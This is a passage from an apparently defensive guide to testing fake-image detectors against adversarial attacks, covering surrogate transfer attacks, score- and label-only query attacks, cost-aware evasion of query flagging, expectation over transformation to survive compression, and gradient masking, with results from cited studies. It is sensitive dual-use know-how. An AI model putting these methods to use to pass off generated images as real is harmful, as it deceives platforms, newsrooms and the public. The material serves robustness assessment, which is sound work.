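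Ho and colleagues combined momentum, blurring, random resizing and several surrogate models, and fooled two detectors with over 97% of their fakes. They did not test these techniques separately. Their full method, which reached about 99%, also uses the target detector's outputs to choose between candidate images, so it isn't a pure transfer attack.

An attack that is stronger on the surrogate can transfer worse to the hidden detector. In *TIGA*, Du, Bao and colleagues (2026) built FGSM and PGD images on a single surrogate with a budget of 16/255. A ResNet-50 detector was fooled by 86.6% of the FGSM fakes but only 28.2% of the PGD fakes. In a white-box test, PGD doing worse than FGSM would suggest bad settings, but in a transfer test it may only mean that PGD fitted the surrogate too closely.

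### RAID: seven detectors and one averaged attack

RAID, the benchmark of ready-made attacked images, tests these ideas on a larger scale. Eddoubi and colleagues started from 4,800 photographs and used four image generators to make a fake counterpart of each, for a total of 24,000 images. They attacked every image, real or fake, at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The main version uses ten PGD steps to raise the average cross-entropy of seven detectors:

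(L₁(x + δ) + L₂(x + δ) + … + L₇(x + δ)) / 7

Two further versions use other attacks, which brings the total to 216,000 attacked images.

Eddoubi and colleagues define "attack success rate" as the relative fall in AUROC, 100 × (clean − attacked) / clean, not as the share of labels flipped. A fall from an AUROC of 1 to 0.5, which is chance, gives a rate of 50%. A rate of 100% requires a fully inverted ranking, which is possible because the attack raises the scores of photographs as well as lowering those of fakes.

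**Choosing the step size.** Eddoubi and colleagues tried three step sizes on 1,000 images, attacking six detectors at a time and testing on the seventh. The table gives the average relative fall in AUROC after ten steps.

| Budget | Steps of 0.01 | Steps of 0.03 | Steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 (0.031) | 64.8% | 57.6% | 40.1% |
| 16/255 (0.063) | 69.8% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| 32/255 (0.125) | – | 86.8% | 87.5% |

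The best step size was between a quarter and a half of the budget. When the step is larger than the budget, as with 0.05 at 8/255, each new step moves every pixel past its original value, so only the last gradient determines whether the pixel ends up higher or lower, and the attack loses the benefit of averaging over steps. Ten steps of 0.01 cannot reach the edge of the largest budget.

Running the chosen settings for 30 steps instead of ten changed the result by at most 4.6 points. More steps usually help in a white-box test, but Eddoubi and colleagues kept to ten because longer runs tend to overfit the surrogates.

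Random noise within the same budgets lowered AUROC by 9.8–15.9%, while the attack lowered it by 64.8–86.8%. Most of the drop under attack therefore came from the direction of the changes rather than from noise in general.

Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each of seven detectors on its own and tested the resulting images on the other six, using 1,000 photographs and 1,000 fakes from each generator. Attacks transferred mainly within an architecture family. Three of the detectors use CLIP, and at a perturbation budget of 16/255, attacking any one of them lowered the AUROC of the other two by at least 77.6%. The same attacks lowered the AUROC of two ResNet-50-style detectors by at most 5.5%. Attacks on either ResNet-style detector lowered the other's AUROC by over 93% but hardly affected two of the CLIP detectors.

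Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. An attack built against one ResNet-style detector lowered the AUROC of a detector that examines small patches by 59.4%, but an attack built against the patch-based detector lowered the ResNet-style detector's AUROC by only 7.6%.

The next table compares single surrogates with the average of all six other detectors. It gives the target's AUROC at 16/255, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

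| Target | Least effective surrogate | Most effective surrogate | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD (CLIP) | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| CLIP, several layers | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| CLIP, trained with reconstructed images | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ConvNeXt, trained with reconstructed images | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 without early shrinking | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
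| Small patches | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Averaging six surrogates beat the most effective single surrogate on only one target, but it works without the attacker knowing which surrogate is most effective. An attacker who picks one surrogate blindly may get almost no effect, while the average lowered every target's AUROC to between 0.02 and 0.36.

The choice of attack mattered at small budgets. At 8/255, the Common Weakness Attack, which is designed for several surrogates, lowered AUROC by an average of 85.7%, compared with 70.6% for PGD. At 32/255, the two were within a point of each other. Auto-PGD, which does well in white-box tests, was only 1.2–1.5 points better than PGD.

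**Detectors outside the pool.** An attack tested on a held-out detector is still built partly on similar detectors. When a CLIP detector is held out, for instance, two other CLIP detectors remain in the pool. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore also tested nine detectors that they had not used to build the images. At 16/255, the AUROC of OmniAID fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and that of DDA from 0.93 to 0.34. The AUROC of the other seven fell much less, by 12.6–27.7% in relative terms.

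For three of those seven, the fall was below 15%, within the range that random noise caused in the original pool. The new detectors had no noise control, so it is hard to say how much of the fall for these three came from the attack. The falls for OmniAID and DDA are far outside that range.

Eddoubi and colleagues also submitted 50 attacked fakes to each of two commercial detectors. Sightengine labelled 66% of the clean versions correctly and none of the attacked ones. HIVE's accuracy on the same fakes fell from 60% to 44% after the attack. Both services labelled all 50 real photographs correctly. The sample is small, and the low accuracy on clean fakes would fail the check in the example specification.

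RAID is most useful as a quick screen because the tester doesn't have to build an attack, a job that took eight hours on one high-end graphics processor. Storing the images as PNG files barely changes the results. A detector that fails on RAID is clearly vulnerable, but one may pass only because it is unlike the seven detectors in the pool, and an attack aimed at it could still succeed.

### Which shared features help an attack transfer

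RAID's seven detectors differ in several ways at once, so the benchmark cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four detectors on the same data, yet attacks designed against UnivFD hardly affected the two ResNet-style ones.

Mamede and colleagues built detectors to separate these influences, using every combination of six network designs (backbones), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contain one type of manipulation, and the fifth contains all four types. This gives 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 detectors and 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target. They define ASR in the usual way, as the share of correctly labelled fakes that the target labels real after the attack.

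The study ran two attacks at 8/255: AutoAttack without its DLR component, and CW-EOT. CW-EOT pushes the raw margin to −1 and, at each step, averages the gradient over ten copies of the image that have been randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled, with noise added. Both attacks succeeded on over 99.7% of fakes on average against the surrogate detectors. Against other detectors, the average success rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT.

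The higher figure for CW-EOT is consistent with random transformations helping attacks transfer. But the two attacks also differ in their loss and in how far they push images past the decision boundary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the transformations.

To measure the effect of a shared backbone, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that share one with pairs that don't, while keeping the pretraining and training data of both detectors fixed. They did the same for the other features. The table shows how many percentage points each shared feature added to the ASR.

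| Surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects are statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone makes two detectors respond similarly to small changes, and that shared training data leads different networks to learn the same fragile cues. They did not measure gradients or internal features, so this explanation is a conjecture.

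Pretraining matters in practice because many developers start from the same public models. With CW-EOT, the average attack success rate was 27–33% when the surrogate and target had the same kind of pretraining and 6–12% otherwise. An attacker who correctly guesses which public model a detector started from can therefore build a much better surrogate, even without the detector's training data.

**The best surrogate for each image.** An average over surrogates doesn't show how often at least one of them works. Mamede and colleagues also counted a fake as flipped if any eligible surrogate, with either attack, produced a version that fooled the target. With all 59 other detectors eligible, the mean ASR was 96.4%. It was still 64.5% when they excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or had trained on all of the target's fakes.

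The stricter pool still contained surrogates with the same pretraining, and a target trained on all four types of manipulation could be attacked using surrogates trained on one of them. The targets' mean AUROC on the full mixture of manipulations was also only 0.75, and detectors with small margins are easier to flip. The 64.5% may therefore overstate the risk to a detector that separates the classes well.

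For an attacker who cannot see the target's outputs, 64.5% is an upper bound on what this pool and these two attacks can achieve. Under the stricter rule, each target has 30 or 40 eligible surrogates, so the two attacks produce 60 or 80 versions of every fake. The 64.5% figure comes from testing all of them against the target and keeping the best, but an attacker without those results has to choose one version. Taking the best of so many attempts can raise the rate considerably. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 60 attempts would flip 70% of the images.

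An attacker who can see the detector's labels could reach the bound by uploading the versions one by one, which takes at most 80 queries per image. A detector that looks safe against transfer attacks can therefore be vulnerable once an attacker can query it even a few times.

### Query attacks that use the score

Some services show a score with every answer, and an attacker can use changes in the score to estimate the gradient. The attacker picks a random direction u, moves the image a small distance ρ each way and compares the margins:

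s = (m(x + ρu) − m(x − ρu)) / 2ρ

The result s is the slope of the margin in that direction. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the gradient, which the attacker can use in PGD. (If the service shows a probability, the attacker can convert it to a logit.)

Estimating a gradient from 25 directions takes 50 queries, two per direction, so the 500 queries that Mavali and colleagues allowed are enough for ten PGD steps. White-box PGD would need only ten backward passes for ten steps, and its gradients would be much better.

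The estimates are rough, as the linear detector illustrates. With N random directions and n inputs, the share of signs estimated correctly is about 0.5 + 0.4 × √(N/n), as long as N is much smaller than n. For 25 directions and 150,528 inputs, that is 50.5%, barely better than chance. Pooling all ten estimates raises it to 51.6%, which at 8/255 lowers the margin from 1.2 to about 1.05. The attacker would need about 16,000 directions, or 32,000 queries, to reach the 62.7% that a flip requires.

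Rounding in saved files is another obstacle. A random change spread evenly over the image needs an l2 size of about 0.76 to shift a typical pixel value by half a rounding step, and rounding mostly erases smaller changes.

Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses only scores, changes random squares of the image, starting with large squares and moving to smaller ones as the search goes on. It doesn't estimate a gradient, so every query tests a candidate image. The attack would work poorly on the linear detector, because that detector's weights have unrelated signs from one pixel to the next. But real networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so changing a whole patch can move the score much further than changing scattered pixels.

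Du and colleagues compared several query attacks on four detectors of generated faces, with 1,000 queries per image and a budget of 16/255. SimBA tries one small change at a time and keeps those that help. R²BA searches over ordinary edits such as blur, compression, noise and lighting. The last column gives BRISQUE, an automatic measure of visible defects (lower is better).

| Attack | Information from the target | ASR on the four detectors | Average BRISQUE |
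|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 1,000 scores | 99.1–100% | 64.3 |
| R²BA | 1,000 scores | 98.4–100% | 24.9 |
| SimBA | 1,000 scores | 51.9–84.3% | 27.5 |
| FGSM from one surrogate | none | 86.6–99.9% | 101.8 |
| PGD from one surrogate | none | 28.2–94.4% | 36.2 |

All four detectors labelled over 95% of clean images correctly, so poor baseline accuracy does not explain the attacks' success. But each had trained on only 12,000 images, with all the fakes from one face generator, and may have learned a narrow set of cues. R²BA's ordinary-looking edits did almost as well as Square Attack and left fewer visible defects, so vulnerability tests should cover such edits as well as pixel noise.

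In tests by Ho and colleagues, Square Attack fooled a ResNet-50 detector with 56.3% of fakes and a DenseNet-121 detector with 56.6%. The success rate of a query attack depends on the number of queries, and Ho and colleagues give no query limit, so we can't tell whether their detectors were more robust than Du and colleagues' or their attack stopped earlier.

An operator can make these attacks harder by revealing less about the detector's scores. A change that shifts the logit of a fake by 0.003 shifts its probability from 0.7700 to 0.7695, which an attacker can't see if the service rounds to whole percentages. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a defender can easily block score-based attacks by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them. These defenses don't move the decision boundary, so an attacker can still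 search for it using labels.

### Query attacks that use only the label

When the service returns only "fake" or "real", most small changes to a fake leave the label unchanged, so the attacker can't tell whether they helped. Attacks therefore start from an image already labelled "real", such as a genuine photograph, and make it more like the fake while keeping that label.

Boundary Attack does this with a random walk. It takes a small random step, then a small step towards the fake, and keeps the result only if the label is still "real". HopSkipJump uses its queries more systematically:

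1. Search along the line between the current image and the fake for the point where the label changes, halving the interval with each query.
2. Make many small random moves around that point and record the label after each one.
3. Average the moves, counting those labelled "real" as positive and those labelled "fake" as negative. The average estimates the direction that leads most quickly away from the "fake" side.
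4. Take a step in that direction and return to the line search.

Consider one round of the attack on the linear detector with two pixels and the margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.9. The fake is at (0.9, 0.3), and the attacker starts from a photograph at (0.1, 0.2). Using six queries along the line between them, the attacker finds a point at (0.613, 0.264), which is just on the "real" side and 0.290 from the fake. Suppose the attacker then uses random moves to find the direction that lowers the margin fastest, (−0.6, −0.8). A step of 0.290 in that direction leads to (0.439, 0.032). A second line search, from there towards the fake, reaches a point 0.217 from the fake, close to the smallest possible distance of 0.200.

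A few random moves are enough to find the direction in a two-pixel image, but an image with 150,528 values needs many more, and each label gives even less information than a score. If a round uses 50 queries for random moves and about ten for searching and stepping, a 1,000-query limit allows only 16 rounds.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection* reports that an attack can take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries in total, while Vassilev and colleagues report fewer than 1,000. Part of the difference may come from how small each attacker has to make the change to the image.

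The search starts from an image that already has the wanted label, so counting labels alone can overstate its success. *MixedTruth* (2026) ran HopSkipJump on 2,000 recordings against a system that detects synthetic speech and synthetic background sound. After 100 queries, nearly every recording had the wanted label, but only 0.13% met all the conditions for a valid attack. An assessor of an image detector should likewise count a flip only when the final image is within the pixel budget of the original.

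*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) attacked a related kind of image detector, one that checks whether a picture came from a particular approved generator. HopSkipJump, with 5,000 queries per image, fooled the detector on 0.14% of the images it had previously caught. The attacks had to keep the LPIPS distance below 0.05, and under that limit even white-box PGD succeeded on only 0.67%. Without the limit, PGD reached 77.6%. The low rates therefore depend heavily on how much visible change the testers allowed, and they don't show that the detector withstands label-only attacks in general.

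### The price of being noticed

Querying a detector can get an attacker blocked. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that about half of the queries in existing label-only attacks get flagged. This happens because random moves around the boundary land on both sides of it. If an operator blocks an account after 50 uploads labelled "fake", an attacker running HopSkipJump would lose the account after roughly 100 queries, well before reaching a 1,000-query limit.

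*Rewriting the Budget* therefore assigns the two kinds of query different prices:

total cost = c × (flagged queries) + (unflagged queries)

Most attacks are designed as if a flagged query were no worse for the attacker than an unflagged one (c = 1). If a flagged query instead counts as 20 unflagged ones, an attack that makes 1,000 queries and has half of them flagged uses the equivalent of 10,500 unflagged queries. An attack that makes 2,000 queries but has only 5% flagged uses the equivalent of 3,900. An assessor who records only the total number of queries could rank these two attacks the wrong way round.

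An attacker can also use fewer queries by starting with a surrogate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested this on an ordinary ImageNet classifier at 16/255. Starting a label-only attack from a perturbation built on CLIP reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images needed at most 12 queries, few enough to look like normal use. The result doesn't directly measure the risk to a two-label detector, but it shows why testing transfer attacks and query attacks separately can miss an attacker who combines them.

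### Black-box tests for the example detector

For the surrogate-only test, the assessor should include at least one CLIP-based and one convolutional surrogate, and check that each works on the clean images. A reasonable start is PGD on the loss averaged across surrogates, with ten steps, each about a quarter to half of the budget. The assessor can report the success rate of attacks on each surrogate alone alongside that of the averaged attack, and run random noise at the same budgets as a control. Any success rate based on the best surrogate for each image belongs with the query attacks, because an attacker would need the target's labels to pick that surrogate.

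For the label-only test, HopSkipJump can start each fake from several genuine photographs and each photograph from several fakes. The queries used to check these starting images count towards the 1,000. A second run can start from the surrogate images that came closest to working, if the assessor can identify them without looking at the target's scores. Every query image should be saved and resized in the same way as a real upload, because HopSkipJump finishes so close to the decision boundary that rounding can easily undo a flip. If the change an image needs still exceeds the 8/255 budget after 1,000 queries, the image counts as "not flipped within 1,000 queries", and the size of that change shows how close the attack came.

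## Testing whether the flip survives compression and resizing

In the tests so far, an altered PNG file goes straight to the detector, but most pictures go through more steps first. A phone or editing program saves the picture as a JPEG, a platform shrinks and compresses it, and someone may download that copy and post it again. Each step changes pixel values, which can erase a perturbation, make the detector less accurate, or both.

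### What platforms do to a picture

Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to three platforms and compared the returned copies with the originals. The last column below is the root-mean-square change in pixel values, calculated from their average squared errors.

| Platform | JPEG quality | Resizing | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
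| Facebook | 61–92 | Widths above 720 pixels shrink to 720 | 4.2/255 |
| X | 87 | Widths above 1,200 pixels shrink to 1,200 | 3.0/255 |
| Telegram | 85 | Heights above 800 pixels shrink to 800 | 3.9/255 |

These changes are about as large as those of an attack with a budget of 4/255, but they are not designed to fool the detector. X does not alter images of up to 768 by 768 pixels, so a small upload can reach a detector there unchanged. Dell'Anna and colleagues also note that platforms often update their processing, so an assessor should record the date of any such measurements.

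JPEG compression removes only some perturbations. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a mixture of 64 patterns that range from flat to very fine, and rounds the amount of each pattern. At quality 50, common software rounds the amount of the flat pattern to a multiple of 16 and the amount of the finest pattern to a multiple of 99.

An attack might add a checkerboard to a flat grey block by alternately raising and lowering neighbouring pixels by 4 steps. This adds about 26 units of the finest pattern and smaller amounts of others, but compression rounds them all to zero, which removes the checkerboard. Raising the whole block by only 2 steps adds 16 units of the flat pattern, which survive. In a textured block, a small change can alter which multiple an amount rounds to, so compression doesn't reliably remove even fine perturbations. Shrinking a picture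 has a similar effect, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels a checkerboard but not a broad shift in brightness.

Compression also removes the fine detail that many detectors rely on. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested 17 detectors on images sent over the internet, and 14 of them became less accurate on fakes. On the same dataset, *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) found that two specialised detectors caught fewer than 1% of fakes after the images were shared on social media. A simple classifier built on MetaCLIP2, a general-purpose image model, was right about 72% of the time.

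Compression can help or hinder someone passing off a fake. Demchenko and colleagues saw both effects when they compressed attacked fakes. At JPEG quality 90, their detectors did slightly better than on the uncompressed attacked images, because compression had disrupted the perturbation. At lower qualities, compression hurt the detectors' performance more than it helped.

### Expectation over transformation

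An attacker who expects compression can prepare for it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for a single perturbation that works across many random alterations of the picture. For a fake, the attacker minimises the average margin

E[m(t(x + δ))] ≈ (m(t₁(x + δ)) + m(t₂(x + δ)) + … + m(tₖ(x + δ))) / k

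where t is a random transformation, such as a resize by a random factor, and t₁ to tₖ are k random draws. At each step, the attacker draws new transformations, applies them to the current image, averages the k gradients and takes an ordinary PGD step. The budget still applies to the uploaded image. For a photograph, the attacker maximises the same average.

A detector with two neighbouring pixels shows what the averaging changes. Suppose its margin is

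m = 5x₁ − x₂ − 1.9

and a platform replaces both pixels with their average half of the time. A fake with the values (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of 0.1 either way. The budget is 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

| Attack | Change | Margin if unprocessed | Margin if averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (−0.03, +0.03) | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| EOT | (−0.03, −0.03) | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The plain attack follows the gradient (5, −1), so it changes the two pixels in opposite directions, and the platform's averaging cancels those changes. With averaging, the gradient is (2, 2). EOT follows the mean of the two gradients, (3.5, 0.5), and therefore lowers both pixels. Its flip survives with or without averaging, but it needs a budget of at least 0.025, while the plain attack can flip the unprocessed image with 0.017. Athalye and colleagues observed the same trade-off in real networks, where a wider range of transformations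 generally required a larger perturbation.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of the transformed copies. The paper also tested a 3D-printed turtle with an adversarial pattern on its surface. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

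A low average margin doesn't guarantee that every copy flips. If one copy has a margin of −3 and another has 0.5, the average is −1.25, but the second copy is still labeled "fake". *Adversarial Deepfakes* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by counting every negative margin as zero, so the attack can lower the average only by reducing the margins of copies that haven't flipped yet.

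With k transformations, each step takes k gradient calculations instead of one. Hussain and colleagues used 12 per step. At that number, the main attack on the example detector would need up to 5.5 million gradient calculations per budget instead of 460,000. An assessor can save time by using fewer restarts, or by using fewer transformations per step, since each step draws new ones.

Plain PGD with a fixed step size is also easier to use here than Auto-PGD. Random transformations make the objective rise or fall by chance, which can lead Auto-PGD to halve its step size too early.

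### Choosing the transformations

The test should resize and compress images the way they are resized and compressed on their route to the detector. Going by figures from Dell'Anna and colleagues, Facebook would shrink a 1,024 by 1,024 upload to 720 pixels, Telegram would shrink it to 800, and X would keep its size, with JPEG qualities between 61 and 92. The detector then shrinks every image to 224 pixels. An assessor can pick one of these routes at random for each copy and compress some copies a second time to represent reposting.

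*Bridging the Gap* (2025), a study of deepfake video, offers a practical way to estimate a platform's compression and resizing when nobody has measured them. Its software compares a small set of uploaded videos with the copies the platform returns, then applies the estimated compression and resizing to other videos offline. An assessor could do the same with images, provided the platform's rules allow the uploads.

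The range of transformations shouldn't be much wider than the route requires. Athalye and colleagues point out that no attack can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, so an attack's failure over an unrealistically wide range is weak evidence about the detector. The range shouldn't be too narrow either, because EOT doesn't guarantee that the attack will survive transformations outside it.

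JPEG compression includes a rounding step whose slope is zero almost everywhere, which blocks the gradient. A common solution is to round normally when calculating the margin but ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient. Hussain and colleagues left compression out of the attack and used blur, noise, shifts and resizing instead. In either case, the final test should use real JPEG files and newly drawn transformations, since the attack may be overfitted to the ones used to create it.

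Real and fake images should also go through the same processing. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that one detector's AUROC seemed to rise by 0.022 after compression at quality 50, partly because the real and fake images had different file formats. When the researchers saved every image at quality 95 before compressing it, the rise shrank to 0.011.

### Early evidence from video detectors

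Hussain and colleagues attacked two detectors that examine deepfake videos frame by frame, then saved the altered frames either uncompressed or as JPEGs. The table gives the share of frames that one detector, XceptionNet, labelled "real", including the few per cent of fakes it would have missed without an attack.

| Attack | Average largest change | Uncompressed | JPEG frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.004 | 99.9% | 58.5% |
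| EOT | 0.013 | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Plain, larger change | 0.008 | 99.9% | 74.7% |
| EOT, smaller change | 0.008 | 99.9% | 85.0% |

When both attacks changed the pixels by 0.008, or about 2/255, EOT gained 10 percentage points on compressed frames. The gain in the first two rows is 40 points, but there the EOT attack also changed the pixels about three times as much as the plain attack. An assessor should therefore compare the two attacks at the same size of change.

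Compression weakened the plain attack less against the other detector, MesoNet, which still labelled 92.7% of the compressed frames "real". EOT also worked when the attackers could see only the detectors' scores, but it raised the average number of queries per frame from 985 to 2,153. On JPEG frames in this setting, EOT raised the success rate against XceptionNet from 63.7% to 83.9% and left the rate against MesoNet almost unchanged.

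Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, used the same averaging to make attacks transfer between detectors, which crop and resize faces differently. They tested four detectors from the top three teams in a deepfake detection contest. Across the 12 pairs of different detectors, the average success rate rose from 38% to 61%. The average size of the change also rose, from 0.0077 to 0.0135. They did not repeat the comparison with changes of equal size, so the transformations may account for only part of the gain.

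### Attacks on current image detectors after degradation

Mavali and colleagues tested whether attacks on still-image detectors survive compression and resizing. They used four detectors, two based on CLIP and two on convolutional networks, and 1,500 images, half of them real. The fakes came from three datasets: one made with Stable Diffusion 1.4, one made with GPT-4o, and Chameleon, whose fakes people had mistaken for real pictures.

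They ran five attacks at 8/255, all without access to the target's parameters:

- **PGD** used one surrogate.
- **The ensemble attack** averaged the gradients of the three detectors other than the target.
- **The diverse-input attack** added random transformations, such as resizing, to the ensemble attack, which makes it a form of EOT.
- **The universal attack** built one perturbation for many images.
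- **The query attack** used up to 500 queries to the target.

The researchers simulated the degradation because platforms limit automated uploads and can change their processing at any time. Medium degradation shrinks images to 75% of their size and saves them at JPEG quality 50. High degradation blurs them, shrinks them to 50%, saves them at quality 20 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 25/255, three times the attack budget.

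Mavali and colleagues consider the medium level closest to ordinary social media. That level uses a lower JPEG quality than any that Dell'Anna and colleagues measured, so it is probably harsher than a single upload to those three platforms. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors and datasets.

| Attack | No degradation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
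| PGD, one surrogate | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Ensemble | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.500 |
| Diverse input | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.282 |
| Universal | 0.076 | 0.410 | 0.528 |
| Query | 0.738 | 0.657 | 0.571 |

The diverse-input attack almost completely inverted the detectors' rankings even after medium degradation. After high degradation, the average AUROC was still 0.282, well below chance. The ensemble attack is the most useful comparison for judging EOT, because both attacks average the same surrogates. The two did equally well on undegraded images, but after high degradation the ensemble attack left the detectors at chance. The universal perturbation lost much more of its effect at the medium level.

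A detector that copes well with compression may still be easy to attack. High degradation alone lowered the AUROC of UnivFD, a CLIP-based detector, only from 0.914 to 0.897. The diverse-input attack with medium degradation lowered it to 0.060.

Mavali and colleagues also compared perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Larger budgets made the images look clearly worse but lowered AUROC only slightly further for most attacks. The researchers conclude that the choice of attack matters more than the budget. The diverse-input attack was the most effective of the five, and its images had the lowest quality scores.

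This conclusion may not hold for compressed images, for two reasons. The strongest attacks had already pushed AUROC close to zero at 8/255, so a larger budget could barely lower it further. The researchers also compared budgets on images that had not been degraded, and results from Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger changes survive compression better.

The same researchers ran the diverse-input attack on 200 images against HIVE, a commercial detector. Its average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.766 at 8/255, and the share of fakes it caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 99% to 30%. HIVE confirmed the results.

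This is the Chameleon test mentioned earlier, in which a larger budget made fakes easier to catch but raised false alarms. AUROC still fell from 0.833 at 4/255 to 0.794 at 8/255, so the detector hadn't become better at telling fakes from photographs. The researchers did not test degraded images on HIVE, so the results don't show how well the attack would survive an upload to a platform.

### Why a test needs four conditions

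To separate the effects of an attack from those of compression, an assessor needs results for clean, degraded, attacked, and attacked and degraded images. For the diverse-input attack and high degradation, the four average AUROCs are:

| | Not degraded | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Not attacked | 0.875 | 0.666 |
| Attacked | 0.000 | 0.282 |

Degradation alone lowers AUROC by 0.209, from 0.875 to 0.666, and the attack lowers it by a further 0.384, to 0.282. Without unattacked degraded images for comparison, the whole drop of 0.593 would seem to come from the attack. High degradation reduces the query attack's effect, narrowing the AUROC gap between attacked and unattacked images from 0.137 to 0.095. The AUROC under attack would suggest the opposite if read alone, because it falls from 0.738 to 0.571.

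Du and colleagues tested compression only on attacked images. At JPEG quality 30, their detectors labelled 29.4% of the fakes attacked with PGD "real". The standard attacks succeeded least often at qualities between 30 and 75, and more often again at quality 10. Perhaps such heavy compression makes the detectors miss fakes even without an attack, but checking this would require testing unattacked images at the same quality.

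If the assessor leaves out the attacked images that were not degraded, the worst result in the table is 0.282. This understates the risk to a newsroom that receives original files by email, because the result for undegraded attacked images is 0.000.

Leaving out images that are both attacked and degraded can lead to overstating or understating an attack's threat. The universal attack's AUROC of 0.076 without degradation overstates its threat on a platform, where medium degradation raises AUROC to 0.410. The diverse-input attack still holds AUROC to 0.015 at that level, so assuming that compression destroys perturbations would understate its threat.

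Testing the clean images shows whether the detector worked before the attack. The convolutional detector Corvi had an AUROC of 1.00 on the Stable Diffusion images but only 0.63 on Chameleon before any attack or degradation. A low score on attacked Chameleon images would therefore be partly due to the detector's existing weakness.

For the example detector, the assessor can count labels at the fixed threshold of 0.31 in all four conditions, separately for fakes and photographs. Each attacked image and its unattacked original should go through the same randomly drawn route, so the two copies differ only because of the attack.

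Suppose the detector still catches 700 of the 920 fakes after compression alone, and 420 of those 700 after the attack and compression together. It misses the other 220 in both conditions. Counting all 500 missed fakes as successes would give the attack a success rate of 54%, but the attack flipped only 280 of the 700 fakes that the detector would otherwise have caught, or 40%.

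## Telling a robust detector from a failed attack

Suppose the main attack flips only 6% of the example detector's fakes at 8/255. The detector may be robust, with few images within the budget that it would label "real", or many such images may exist and the attack failed to find them. The assessor needs further tests because the success rate alone can't distinguish these cases.

### How a detector can hide its gradients

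The best-known cause of failed attacks is gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attack without making the model robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely, leaving them with at most 9% accuracy, and the other partially.

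Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms of masking. The first is "shattered" gradients, which are missing or wrong, usually because the model contains a step such as rounding. Suppose the linear detector with 150,528 inputs first rounds every stored pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17, which leaves 16 levels per colour. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and can fail even if the detector is vulnerable.

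The detector is no safer, though. Moving every value by eight steps carries about 8 in 17 of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 17 steps, so the average movement after rounding is still eight steps. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can therefore lower the logit by about 4.72, as much as without the rounding, which is more than enough to flip a fake with a margin of 1.2.

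Athalye and colleagues attack such a detector the way others attack JPEG compression, by ignoring the rounding only when they calculate the gradient. Their general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), can replace any component that causes trouble in that calculation with a smooth approximation. The attack worked far less well against some defences when they also used the approximation to calculate the margin.

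A detector that randomly resizes the image or adds random noise has stochastic gradients, which differ from one run to the next. Expectation over transformation addresses this by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

"Vanishing" and "exploding" gradients come from long chains of network evaluations. If each of 50 evaluations halves the gradient, less than a trillionth of it remains, and if each doubles it, the gradient grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Some fake-image detectors contain such chains because they run an image generator's whole denoising process. Athalye and colleagues avoid calculating a gradient through the chain by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

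### A case among fake-image detectors

Developers can mask gradients without meaning to. In *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The table gives white-box success rates for two of these detectors, CNNSpot and one built on the small network MobileNet. The first two attacks start from the unaltered image, and the third, PGD, starts from a random point within the budget.

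| Detector and source of fakes | Plain steps | Steps with momentum | PGD, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, ProGAN | 52.1% | 52.1% | 78.3% |
| MobileNet, ProGAN | 75.4% | 75.4% | 97.6% |
| CNNSpot, Stable Diffusion | 78.3% | 78.3% | 99.3% |
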